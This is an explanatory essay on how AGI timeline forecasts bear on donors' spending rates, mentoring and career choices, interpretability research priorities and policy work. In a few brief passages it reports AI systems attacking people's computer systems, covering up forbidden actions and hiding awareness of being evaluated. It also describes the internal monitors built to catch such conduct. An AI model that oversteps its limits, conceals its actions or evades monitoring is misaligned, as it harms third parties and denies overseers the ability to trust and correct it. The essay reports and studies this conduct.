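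His second model assumes that work today attracts more work later, in proportion to the total already done. This favours whichever case has had less work so far, and the median estimate was that the late case had received three times as much as the early one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on the late case about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early case. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. The inputs were very rough. Estimates of how much more work the late case would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times, and he noted that switching from one colleague's numbers to another's could reverse the conclusion. His early period runs to 2035, so the low probability his colleagues gave to early AI also looks dated now.

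In an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*, the economist Philip Trammell argued that donors should invest their money and let later generations use the larger sum with better knowledge. He thought these gains outweighed the risk that the money would be lost or that society's values would change. Cook and Corlouer say his formal model has constant interest, diminishing returns and a low discount rate that allows for existential risk.

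The share formula above depends on the same factors. If the only reason to spend soon is a 2% yearly chance that some other catastrophe makes the work pointless, which is Cook and Corlouer's guess, the formula gives a spending rate of 0.8% a year at a 5% return. A ten-year median for AGI raises this rate roughly tenfold. So patient and urgent donors can agree about the mathematics and disagree only about the risk that they will have no later chance to use the money. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a recent defence of patience, concedes that nobody has a simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

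An earlier attempt to include AGI, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, treated all AI safety donors as a single decision-maker. It found that shorter timelines call for faster spending, but that the best rate stays at or below 5% a year even with an aggressive timeline. It offered the first finding only tentatively, because it acknowledged that its model is not correct.

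Cook and Corlouer's model is much more detailed. A single funder starts with $4 billion and divides its spending between research and "influence", meaning control over AI development through personal connections or policy. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first, and this rate falls towards 8.5%. Influence has a half-life of under three years and becomes more expensive as others compete for it. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a lot, then little again. A computer searches for the spending plan that makes success most likely.

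The table gives the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much better the best plan does than spending a constant 4%.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5 to 6.5% (2%) |

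Donors were spending at most 3% of their money a year on AI safety at the time. Under the model, they should have spent more, whatever their median estimate of when AGI will arrive. But the median greatly affects how much more, especially if safety is hard. In that case, a funder with a 2050 median gains almost nothing by departing from a steady 4% a year.

Contrary to the simple rule, the recommended spending rate fell when Cook and Corlouer assumed that capital would grow more slowly. This may be because a funder that expects to be rich can spend enough to reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve, while a poorer one has to save first. In a separate test, a funder with ten times the money spent at a much higher rate, and its discounted chance of success rose from 32% to 67%.

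They also tested a fire alarm, a signal from which the funder learns exactly when AGI will come, so that it can spend some of its savings at the last minute. The alarm also raised spending before the signal came, although one might expect it to favour saving.

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook estimated them, and wrote that he spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The model leaves out safety research that the funder doesn't pay for, which they considered its biggest weakness, and assumes that spending can't delay AGI. In November 2022, an addition to the post replaced most of the single guesses with ranges. With those ranges, the best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are far below 35%, but they came from a small number of simulated cases.

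A second version of the model separates building capacity from "crunching", which means using it up on work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. With a 2030 median, the funder should crunch 5% to 10% of its capacity each year, and with later medians at most about 3%. In every case the heaviest crunching starts after the most likely year for AGI. A reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this so counterintuitive that they asked whether it was a reason to reject the model. The late start follows from the assumption that capacity grows faster than the chance of AGI declines. The model also assumes that AGI has very little chance of arriving in the first few years after the model's start date, which few forecasters would accept if they ran the model today.

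### How fast large donors are spending

Coefficient Giving now spends much faster than it did when Cook and Corlouer wrote. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025 and was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving reported that the assets of Good Ventures, its largest funder, rose by roughly 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025. Unless those assets have since risen steeply again, the foundation is giving away a larger share of them.

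AI safety spending rose even faster than the foundation had planned. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase much in 2026, because staff might spend their time creating new organisations that could absorb more money later. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025. It explained that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. None of the formal models includes this reason. Some of the committed money will not be spent immediately. A recent grant to Epoch, for example, is meant to last three years, so part of it will stay in Epoch's account until later.

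Coefficient Giving applies similar reasoning to global health. If transformative AI goes safely, it could make the world so much richer that poor countries need less charity, and money saved until then would do less good. The foundation wrote that shorter timelines therefore "push us to spend down a fixed pot" of health funding faster. In 2026 it raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion.

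Coefficient Giving called the increase a "one-off surge" and attributed it mainly to its growing expectations of future giving by Good Ventures and others, rather than to AI timelines. Good Ventures had also long preferred to spend faster, a preference GiveWell had already cited when explaining the original $175 million.

Donors with new AI fortunes may give at a different pace. Berger estimates about $40 billion a year in new philanthropy by assuming that donors will give away 10% of their assets annually, which is faster than the best constant rate in Cook and Corlouer's simulations. Pollard quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks the sense of peril around AI should make these donors feel more urgency than earlier ones but finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Many Anthropic employees also can't sell or give away most of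 their shares until next spring.

Much of this money depends on AI companies' share prices, and The Next Web pointed out that funding for independent scrutiny of AI now rises and falls with the value of the companies under scrutiny. One advantage for safety funders is that money will probably be plentiful when AGI looks close. But if AI stalls and share prices crash, the field could have decades of work left and little money to pay for it. A funder who gives that outcome a reasonable chance should keep some savings outside AI.

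The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, faces this decision on the largest scale. *$1 billion is not enough* argues that it should plan to spend everything within a decade, at tens of billions of dollars a year, because OpenAI itself expects AGI within five years. The paper adds that if AI is a bubble, the foundation should sell even more of its shares while the price is high. Following this advice would cost the foundation a great deal if the shares rose tenfold and the money were still useful afterwards, as MacAskill and Davidson expect. Both sides think AGI may be close, but they disagree about how useful money will be once it arrives.

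## Recruiting, training and career choice

Much of the money in AI safety pays for people, who take time to train. Wentworth thought a brilliant newcomer would need three to five years of study, whereas an experienced engineer might start next month. A research group that can fund one salary could hire either. An established researcher can mentor the newcomer or continue their own research, and the newcomer can begin a doctorate or look for a job immediately.

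### A mentor's year

Suppose a mentor gives up a year of research, spread over three years, to train someone who produces nothing useful during that time. The trainee then does a year of work each year until AGI arrives. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant and the median time to arrival is *m* years, the trainee's expected output is (*m*/ln 2) × 2^(−3/*m*) years of work. The first factor is how long the trainee can expect to work if the training ends before AGI arrives, and the second is the chance that it does.

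The last column of the table compares hiring an engineer who can start now with hiring a student who needs four years of training. It shows how many times as productive as the engineer the student must become to be the better choice.

| Median | Chance of finishing three years' training | Trainee's expected output | How productive the student must become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.81 | 11.7 years | 1.3 times |
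| 5 years | 0.66 | 4.8 years | 1.7 times |
| 3 years | 0.50 | 2.2 years | 2.5 times |
| 2 years | 0.35 | 1.0 years | 4 times |
| 1 year | 0.13 | 0.2 years | 16 times |

Mentoring is therefore worth a year of the mentor's time unless the median estimate puts AGI about two years away or less. The threshold falls to 18 months after accounting for the chance that AGI also cuts short the mentor's own research. The hiring decision is more sensitive to timelines. A student who will become one and a half times as productive as the engineer is the better choice if the median is ten years, but not if it is five.

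With a two-year median, mentoring produces nothing in almost two cases out of three. The trainee's output averages one year only because a trainee who finishes can expect to work for nearly three years. The result therefore depends heavily on the chance that AGI arrives late. With a three-year median, replacing the constant yearly chance of AGI with a bell curve that has a standard deviation of one year cuts the trainee's expected output from 2.2 years to 0.4. On a curve that narrow, mentoring is worthwhile only if the median is at least 3.9 years.

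A small chance of a very long wait has the opposite effect. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that AGI was more than 25 years away, and that chance alone adds at least 2.2 years to the work expected from a trainee. Even someone who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive before the training ends would expect 1.2 years of work from the trainee if the other 10% follows the ten-year row of the table.

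According to Patel, Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2027, but it isn't obvious what this forecast implies for a mentor. If superintelligence has the same chance of arriving each year and the median is one year away, mentoring is a poor use of time, but a 10% chance that it is decades away would be enough to make mentoring worthwhile. With Erdil's median of 2040, the formula gives about 17 years of work. These calculations also count a year of work in 2045 as equal to a year of work now, which overstates the value of training if the field is least prepared for an early AGI.

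AI may take over safety research before AGI arrives. If it does so a year before, the trainee's expected output falls to 1.7 years with a three-year median and 0.7 years with a two-year median, and the threshold for mentoring rises to about 2.3 years. But AI could also make trained people more productive while they are still needed. If the trainee could do three times as much by directing AI agents, expected output with a two-year median would rise from 0.7 to 2.2 years. The mentor's own research would also benefit, but by less if the mentor would have done much of it before the agents were good enough.

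### How quickly programmes produce researchers

*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 scholars who continued their research in an extension phase of MATS, one of the programmes that Coefficient Giving has funded. About five months after the programme, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. Three quarters had published something, counting blog posts and code as well as papers, and a conference had accepted 57% of those.

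This looks much faster than three to five years, but the figures measure different things. MATS selects its scholars, and many presumably arrive after years of technical study. Getting a full-time job also doesn't prove that someone can lead research, and some of these people would have found such jobs without MATS. A later survey received 123 replies, mostly from engaged or successful alumni, and *C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?* cautions that their accounts of how much MATS helped are subjective.

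The data are still useful for deciding whether to train people who already have most of the skills they need. Suppose six months of training takes one month of a mentor's time and has a 61% chance of producing a full-time researcher who wouldn't otherwise have joined the field. Even if the median estimate for AGI's arrival is one year away, that month of mentoring yields about 0.6 years of expected research work. The arrival date matters far less for a short conversion course for engineers than for a plan that starts with undergraduates.

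Mentors may be scarcer than students. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, so it can't grow much without finding more mentors or giving each one more fellows. Training can eventually ease this shortage. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 16 respondents reported benefits beyond jobs and publications, and several people said they had started research organisations. Those organisations may train others, a benefit the example above leaves out. Because this benefit takes time, it adds most to the value of training when AGI is far off.

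There is little sign that established programmes have become shorter. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) describes three-month fellowships at the organisation, which researches AI governance, and its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes one that ran from January to April. Constellation, an AI safety centre in Berkeley, will run its Astra fellowship for five months in 2027, according to Isaac O's *Astra Fellowship 2027* (2026).

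The newer programmes are often for people who already have a career. In November, cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) added listings for a residency of six weeks to six months at Anthropic for established technical leaders, a fellowship for senior security professionals, and a course in Washington for technical people moving into policy. Short timelines would be a good reason to recruit such people, but so would a sudden supply of money and a shortage of managers to spend it, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

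At least one new programme was set up within days. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (2026), by a founder of the programme who writes as keesbrinkmans, describes a two-week course in San Francisco for people who want to found AI safety organisations. When the founders heard they had funding, they decided to launch the course a week later, although they had not yet designed it. Five people signed up in the first two days, three of them spam, but by the fifth day the founders had 30 participants and were turning good candidates away. This shows how fast a team can recruit people who are ready to start, but it is not yet known whether the participants will found anything useful.

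### 80,000 Hours takes a bet

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but continued to cover many others. In spring 2025 it decided to put its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well.

In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours said it was making this change mainly because AGI might come much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years before. It also thought people had a limited time to influence AGI before governments and companies settled on laws and norms. It planned to do more headhunting for AI jobs, publish very little new work on unrelated subjects, and do almost no research into careers outside AI. It kept its old articles online and went ahead with a general career guide that was nearly finished.

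80,000 Hours soon changed the forecast behind this decision. It had written that companies might plausibly develop AGI "by 2030". Early in 2026 it replaced this with "within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It kept the same strategy, which was reasonable if the strategy depended on AGI being plausible within ten years rather than on a particular date. Keeping the strategy also makes it harder to tell what forecast would have led 80,000 Hours to choose differently.

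80,000 Hours admitted that it was "taking a bet" and promised to look for signs that the plan was going wrong. A reader, untanglerfish, wanted it to name those signs in advance. For instance, it could promise to return to its broader work if investment in AI fell below a stated amount, or if models failed a chosen benchmark by 2030. This would be a useful safeguard, because an organisation that has hired AI specialists and built an audience interested in AI will find it harder to recognise that it was wrong.

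In the announcement, 80,000 Hours also suggested that people in any field check whether their actions match their own estimates of when AGI will arrive, and consider work that produces results sooner. But it did not think everyone should switch to working on AI, and it told readers to consider their circumstances and how well a job would suit them.

### Advice for people starting out

Nikola Jurkovic went much further in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024), telling readers to "speedrun everything". Jurkovic, who had led workshops on planning for short timelines, expected in December 2024 that AGI would arrive in about three years, and defined it as AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. Jurkovic advised anyone who plans to do one thing in order to do another later to consider trying the second thing now. For example, someone who means to spend a year at an unimportant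 machine-learning company to gain credentials might apply directly to a company building AGI.

This advice follows from the post's scenario, in which AI agents do most of the research from 2027, and by the end of 2028 people can no longer contribute to the technical work. Until then, the main purpose of safety research in this scenario is to control the agents that will take over from human researchers. Jurkovic therefore told people outside the leading companies to multiply the importance of any project by the chance that somebody inside would use it. A student who trains for four years and then publishes from a university would do badly by that measure.

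Some of the advice doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Jurkovic warned against ruining one's health by overworking, since the habits people can sustain for three years are much the same as those they can sustain for ten. When a commenter asked whether anyone could still affect the outcome if AGI was so close, Jurkovic replied that progress might be harder, but each new person would add proportionally more to a small field.

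In a talk at Stanford in June 2026, Anthropic scientist Jascha Sohl-Dickstein said that if AGI arrives within three years, a doctorate followed by a postdoctoral job and tenure is no longer a safe default, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026). He said a researcher could spend two years on a result that a new model then surpasses with a single prompt. He recommended working on problems where researchers benefit as AI improves, including AI safety and the use of AI in science.

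However, students can do useful work during a doctorate. Suppose a student does half as much useful work each year for five years as they would have done in a job. With a ten-year median, the doctorate is the better choice if it leaves them at least 1.2 times as productive afterwards as the job would have. With a three-year median, they would have to be at least 2.1 times as productive. Few doctorates can be relied on to achieve that, but a student working on AI safety under a good supervisor might do more than half as much useful work during the doctorate, because they would start early.

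Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave less drastic advice on its podcast in May 2026. He accepted that AGI might come by 2028 or 2030, but thought it could also take until the 2030s, or that progress could stall for decades. He said most people shouldn't plan as if they had "three years or nothing", because a new graduate can do little in three years, while someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much.

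If Todd's lower figure is right, the graduate's influence doubles about every three years. By the same rule as for saving money, building influence is then better than using it at once if the median AGI date is more than three years away. At the higher figure, the threshold is 18 months. An established official whose influence is barely growing should act now under almost any forecast. Todd therefore advises younger people to aim at somewhat later dates and established people to concentrate on the next few years. *Your Biggest Lever*, Cognitive Revolution's interview with him, describes this as asking when one's own impact will peak instead of when AGI will arrive.

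The 10 and 100 are guesses, and most people who set out to become influential officials don't succeed. But Todd gave some evidence that starting early can help. In 2015 or 2016, 80,000 Hours put out a small call for people to work on AI, and he said those who followed it are now often senior in nonprofits, safety teams or government. He didn't say how many had left the field. He also said people with experience in business or communications can move into many useful jobs within a couple of months, so they have less reason to wait.

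### When the forecast is wrong

Jurkovic's forecasts show the risk of planning a degree around a forecast. In February 2026 Jurkovic moved the median for AGI to the end of 2029, after finding the original predictions for 2025 "a bit too bullish". In November Jurkovic moved it back to around the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. A student who began a four-year doctorate in December 2024 would finish a year before the February median and a year after the November one. Wiblin found that expert opinion in general has been no steadier.

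In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) now expects superintelligence around early 2028 if nobody slows AI down. The post says that most people in AI safety without technical jobs are pursuing plans unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months, and should probably campaign to pause AI development or slow it greatly instead. Jurkovic still wants some people to work on alignment in case superintelligence arrives soon. On this schedule, even a five-month fellowship would take up much of the time left.

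People who give up training because of such a forecast suffer most of the harm if it is wrong. A student who left university in 2024 would spend many years without the degree, and perhaps without the skills, if AGI did not arrive until 2040. If AGI arrived in 2027, a student who had stayed would have missed a chance to help but would have lost less personally, since AGI would have upset everyone else's career plans too. Their advisers would not suffer either loss. A commenter on the 2024 post offered Jurkovic a bet on whether superintelligence would arrive by the middle of 2029. Jurkovic declined for the time being, unsure what money or agreements would be worth afterwards. That is a sensible reason to decline, but a student who drops out is risking more than Jurkovic would have.

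Skipping training could also make people worse at working with AI. Krishnamurthi (2026), in *Advice to the New College Student in the AI Era*, argues that AI tools are most useful to people who already know a subject well. They have years of questions they want answered, and doing things by hand has taught them to notice when a result is wrong. A newcomer may not realise that the AI has failed. Krishnamurthi, who teaches computer science, is writing for students in general, and his argument assumes that people will keep checking AI's work for years. If they do, AI safety will need people with this kind of judgement more than most fields will.

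A student who can't tell which forecast to believe could take a leave of absence, if their university allows it, and spend five months on a fellowship. That would let them find out whether they are good at safety research and still go back to finish the degree.

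## Choosing research agendas and policy work

Researchers who study today's language models are betting that the first dangerous AI will be similar enough to these models for their results to apply. That seems more likely if AGI comes soon.

### Whether the date tells researchers what kind of AI to study

Daniel Paleka raised this objection in the comments on Wentworth's 2022 post. He thought the first dangerous models would probably resemble those of 2022 if AGI arrived within ten years, but might not if it took ten to thirty. His example was interpretability. The language models of 2022 were transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Methods for understanding transformers might fail completely on another type, even if the new system wasn't deceptive. Paleka thought only one insight from Anthropic's 2022 interpretability papers had a chance of applying more widely. This was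 superposition, the hypothesis that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

Wentworth agreed that researchers need to know which design will take off first, and said that evidence about this is the main benefit of studying timelines. But he considered it a separate question from when AGI will arrive, and thought most people who estimate dates would do more good by asking it directly, or by asking what properties that design will have. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, warned that good answers would also help AI companies, because they would amount to simple, easily tested advice on how to improve existing designs.

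Adam Jermyn replied that the date helps to predict the design. If AGI comes soon, it will probably be something like a transformer, because nobody will have had time to invent a replacement and make it work. Wentworth accepted the correlation but thought the causation ran from the design to the date. Jermyn then asked him to imagine that humanity permanently lost the ability to make chips. In that case, Jermyn would expect AGI much later, for a reason unrelated to which design is ahead today, and the long wait would give researchers time to discover designs that need far less computing power.

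A deliberate slowdown could have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to coordinate on pacing the most advanced AI development. If a slowdown lasted many years, work on today's models might become less useful, though researchers would have more time to do other work.

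A researcher choosing a project can use the correlation regardless of the direction of causation. Suppose the first dangerous system has a 90% chance of resembling today's models if it arrives within ten years, and a 40% chance if it arrives later. A project on current models does 1 unit of good if the system resembles them and 0.2 if it doesn't, while a more general project does 0.7 in both cases. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant and the median is ten years away, the chance of resemblance is 65%. The project on current models then has an expected value of 0.72, slightly above the general project's 0.7. If the median is thirty years away, its expected value falls to 0.60 and the general project is better. The two are equally good at a median of about 12 years.

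In this example, the date matters only because it is evidence about the design. Wentworth would be right that a researcher who knew the design could ignore the date. But nobody knows the design for certain, so Paleka and Jermyn have the better argument for anyone choosing a project now. GPT-3's successors have also kept improving since 2022 without a wholly new kind of AI, which favours work on current models.

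Later work has cast doubt on superposition, the one idea that Paleka expected to carry over. Researchers had blamed superposition for neurons that were hard to interpret, such as one in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examined InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that early interpretability researchers had studied closely. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to the people who first looked at them. Cammarata found that ordinary improvements to the network's architecture made 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, with no change to the model's size or training data.

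This supports Paleka's view that findings can depend heavily on a network's design. But the newer designs were easier to understand, not harder, as he had feared. Cammarata calls his wider conclusion a working hypothesis and says researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

### Anthropic's move to work that helps within 18 months

Anthropic's interpretability team used to spend most of its effort on a long project to break neural networks down into interpretable parts and explain how those parts work together to produce a model's behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that the team had changed course over the past year. It now favours research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies that describe models' thinking in less detail.

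Lindsey's reasons mostly concern problems Anthropic already has. Developers often monitor a model by reading its outputs and written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

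The team also investigates misbehaviour. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. To explain such an incident, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also wants to predict how training will affect the alignment of future models, because alignment training "often generalizes poorly" to new situations.

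The other reason was that the long project had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language was going well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this, using two copies of a language model. The first learns to turn a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the second learns to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the model's internal activity.

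Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. However, the training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other means. Lindsey says that Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools on its products, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

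None of this required a forecast of AGI. An AI company whose products attack strangers' computers needs to find out why, even if AGI is thirty years away, and switching from a method that is going badly to one that is going well makes sense regardless. So the change at Anthropic is weaker evidence that timelines guide research than the 18-month figure suggests.

However, this goes against Wentworth's advice to keep looking for deeper understanding unless AGI is very close. Suppose the long project would need ten more years. If the median estimate for AGI is two years away, the project has a 3% chance of finishing in time, and the team would lose little by giving it up. If the median is ten years away, the chance is 50%, and the team may have given up something valuable. Amodei has described interpretability as something people could succeed at before models become overwhelmingly powerful,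 so Anthropic's leadership has been thinking of it as a race for some time.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues said they had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving problems that stand in the way of AGI going well, choosing the ones their skills suit best. They took their opening example from Lindsey's team, which had altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to reduce its awareness of being tested. Since one team was learning from the other, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be.

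Cammarata's results are a reason to doubt that both teams are right. If networks are already fairly easy to read, the long project may need much less time than they assumed, especially now that researchers can use many AI agents to run experiments. A team that expects AGI in three years might then have time to finish it. Other researchers would need to reproduce his results on the largest language models before a funder could rely on them.

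### Theory, and the plan to leave some of it to AI

Theoretical research usually takes longer to become useful than monitoring does. In the comments on Wentworth's post, sudo compared the choice to one that companies face when building self-driving cars. A company that needs an impressive demonstration soon can use detailed maps, special road markings and a rule for each awkward case. A company that wants a car to drive anywhere would probably do better developing a general learning system, even though it might have nothing to show for years.

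Some theorists are trying to get useful results sooner. *PIRAMID progress and plans* describes a group doing fundamental research, including work on learning theory, and sets out what each of its teams hopes to achieve in the next 6 to 12 months. The group offers its early results as evidence that the larger effort is viable, and expects to revise some of its bets. By 2024, Wentworth had also decided that his theory of natural abstraction was ready for practical tests. His mathematics had handled approximations badly, and once he thought he had fixed this, he wanted to build a product and get feedback from users.

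Short-term targets let a funder stop a failing project sooner, which is useful however far off AGI is. But even if a theorem is finished on schedule, turning it into a method that engineers can use may take another ten years, so AGI's arrival date can still matter, as in the earlier example of a twenty-year programme.

AI may be able to finish some of this work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company might plausibly have an "intern-level" AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal and was making strong progress towards the second (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). The company defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some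 that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, but even a rough estimate makes it reasonable to ask which alignment problems people should leave until AI can solve them.

Suppose a problem would take a human team five years, and OpenAI meets its March 2028 target with a system that works ten times as fast. If the team starts in December 2026, it will have done 15 months of work by then, and the AI will need another four and a half months to finish. If nobody starts until March 2028, the AI will need six months. The early start therefore changes the outcome only if the deadline for solving the problem falls between four and a half and six months after March 2028. If the AI is only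 twice as fast as the team, the early start saves seven and a half months, which is much more likely to matter.

The plan fails if people don't have those months. CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic is in effect racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and would then pause and use its lead over competitors for alignment research. This is CA23's reading of the company's behaviour, and Anthropic has not announced such a plan. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month. The AI would have to work 45 times as fast as people to finish solving the problem in a month, even with the human team's early start.

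Anthropic's lead is hard to estimate, and governments could give the company more time by making its competitors pause too. Still, leaving a long list of essential problems for the last few weeks would be risky.

Some problems are also poorly suited to being handed to AI. An AI research intern that can carry out well-defined tasks won't help much with alignment theory if the hardest part is defining the task. And people have to be able to detect errors and sabotage before they hand research over to AI, so they can't leave that to the systems they are trying to check. OpenAI announced its research intern one day after acknowledging another case of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's work on monitors is therefore sensible preparation for handing research over to AI, while a long proof that a computer can check may be safe to postpone.

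### Making people smarter first

MIRI's leaders would like people to become more intelligent before they attempt alignment. Besides uploading, one way to do this is reprogenetics, which uses genetic technology to let parents influence their children's traits. This would be slow, because scientists would have to develop the technology and the children would then have to grow up.

One commenter thought precise timelines don't matter much in practice, although large jumps in the chance of upheaval within a few years can. An advocate of reprogenetics replied that funders had turned the idea down several times because they expected AGI too soon for reprogenetics to matter. The advocate guessed that these funders, if they had a coherent view, put the chance of AGI within twenty years at something like 90%, and argued that they should then care a great deal whether the right figure is 90% or 40%.

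Suppose reprogenetics needs ten years of development and another twenty for the first children to become researchers. If AGI has a 90% chance of arriving within twenty years and the yearly chance is constant, the plan has about a 3% chance of producing researchers before AGI arrives. If AGI has a 40% chance of arriving within twenty years, the plan has a 46% chance. To choose reprogenetics over a project that is certain to finish in time, a funder with the first forecast would need it to do about 32 times as much good if it succeeds. A funder with the second would need it to do only about twice as much.

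But funders usually bring a technology forward rather than decide by themselves whether it will ever exist. If a grant makes the first researchers available after 29 years instead of 30, it raises the chance that they arrive before AGI by 0.4 percentage points on the first forecast and 1.2 on the second. This threefold difference is much smaller than the difference between 3% and 46%. The advocate also argued that a funder doesn't need to be confident that AGI is 50 years away to support the work, and that reprogenetics is short of money. Both arguments are stronger if the plan would do an enormous amount of good.

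It is uncertain whether making people smarter would help with alignment. A sceptic replied that smarter people might race to build AGI faster, or might fail to solve alignment too. The advocate answered that alignment needs more brainpower than building AGI, because researchers can easily tell when a system has become more capable but not whether it will keep its goals as it grows smarter. More people of very high ability would then help alignment more than they helped AI companies. Another reader thought the need for brainpower was only weak evidence of how hard alignment is for society as a whole, because Newton's physics probably demanded more individual brilliance than the steam engine, yet the steam engine may have been harder for society to produce.

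The sceptic also thought that the heads of AI companies were already very intelligent and still reasoned poorly about the risks. If the benefits are this disputable, funders can't decide based on AGI's arrival date alone. A funder who expects AGI within five years has a good reason to say no, unless the grant is meant to prepare for a long pause. A funder who sees a 60% chance that AGI is more than twenty years away has to examine the idea itself.

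### Policy work for early and late AGI

Policy work ranges from an AI company's internal rules to international treaties, and some of it takes far longer than the rest. One detailed scheme from 2022 sorts this work by whether AGI arrives before or after 2030. For the earlier case, the scheme recommends persuading AI companies to take the dangers seriously, recruiting senior researchers and highly motivated young people, and being wary of plans that require many parties to cooperate. For the later case, it recommends building up the wider AI safety community, including in China, and working with national governments.

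The scheme attaches a probability to each recommendation, such as 80% for building the AI safety community in China. That is the chance that the work is more promising if AGI comes after 2030 than if it comes before. As one reader complained, the probability doesn't measure how much more promising the work would be, and a funder dividing a budget would need to know that.

The argument for working with companies was that only a few could build AGI before 2030 and some already employed people who worried about safety, so anybody who changed a company's practices could have a large effect quickly. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes making such a move after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where his team investigated when transformative AI might come and how dangerous it might be. At Anthropic, he took a job helping to design Claude's character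 and the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

Companies can also finish safety projects quickly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, to build a method that finds jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027, but it finished in October 2026. In September it also said it planned to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own risk assessment staff have, and by mid-October six people from METR had access similar to an employee's.

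A critic of the 2022 scheme doubted that companies would accept costly rules just because activists asked, and thought they would do so only when a powerful state threatened them with fines or prison, or made the rules a condition of selling their products. Anthropic's recent record shows that a willing company can do more than the critic expected. But a voluntary promise binds only the company that makes it, and that company can withdraw it. Work inside companies is therefore most attractive when there is too little time to pass a law.

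The scheme gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect if AGI came before 2030. A strong effect would be something like forcing AI companies to isolate their most advanced models from the outside world during training. One reader thought this was too pessimistic about governments and compared AI with cyber weapons, which private firms largely develop but states fund and direct. The reader also pointed out that the European Union was already preparing rules for general-purpose AI.

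Governments have since done more than the scheme's author expected, though still not enough to count as what the author considered strong action. The EU's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025. It requires developers of the most powerful ones to test them, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. In September 2025 California passed a law, SB 53, that makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Neither law forces a company to isolate a model while training it.

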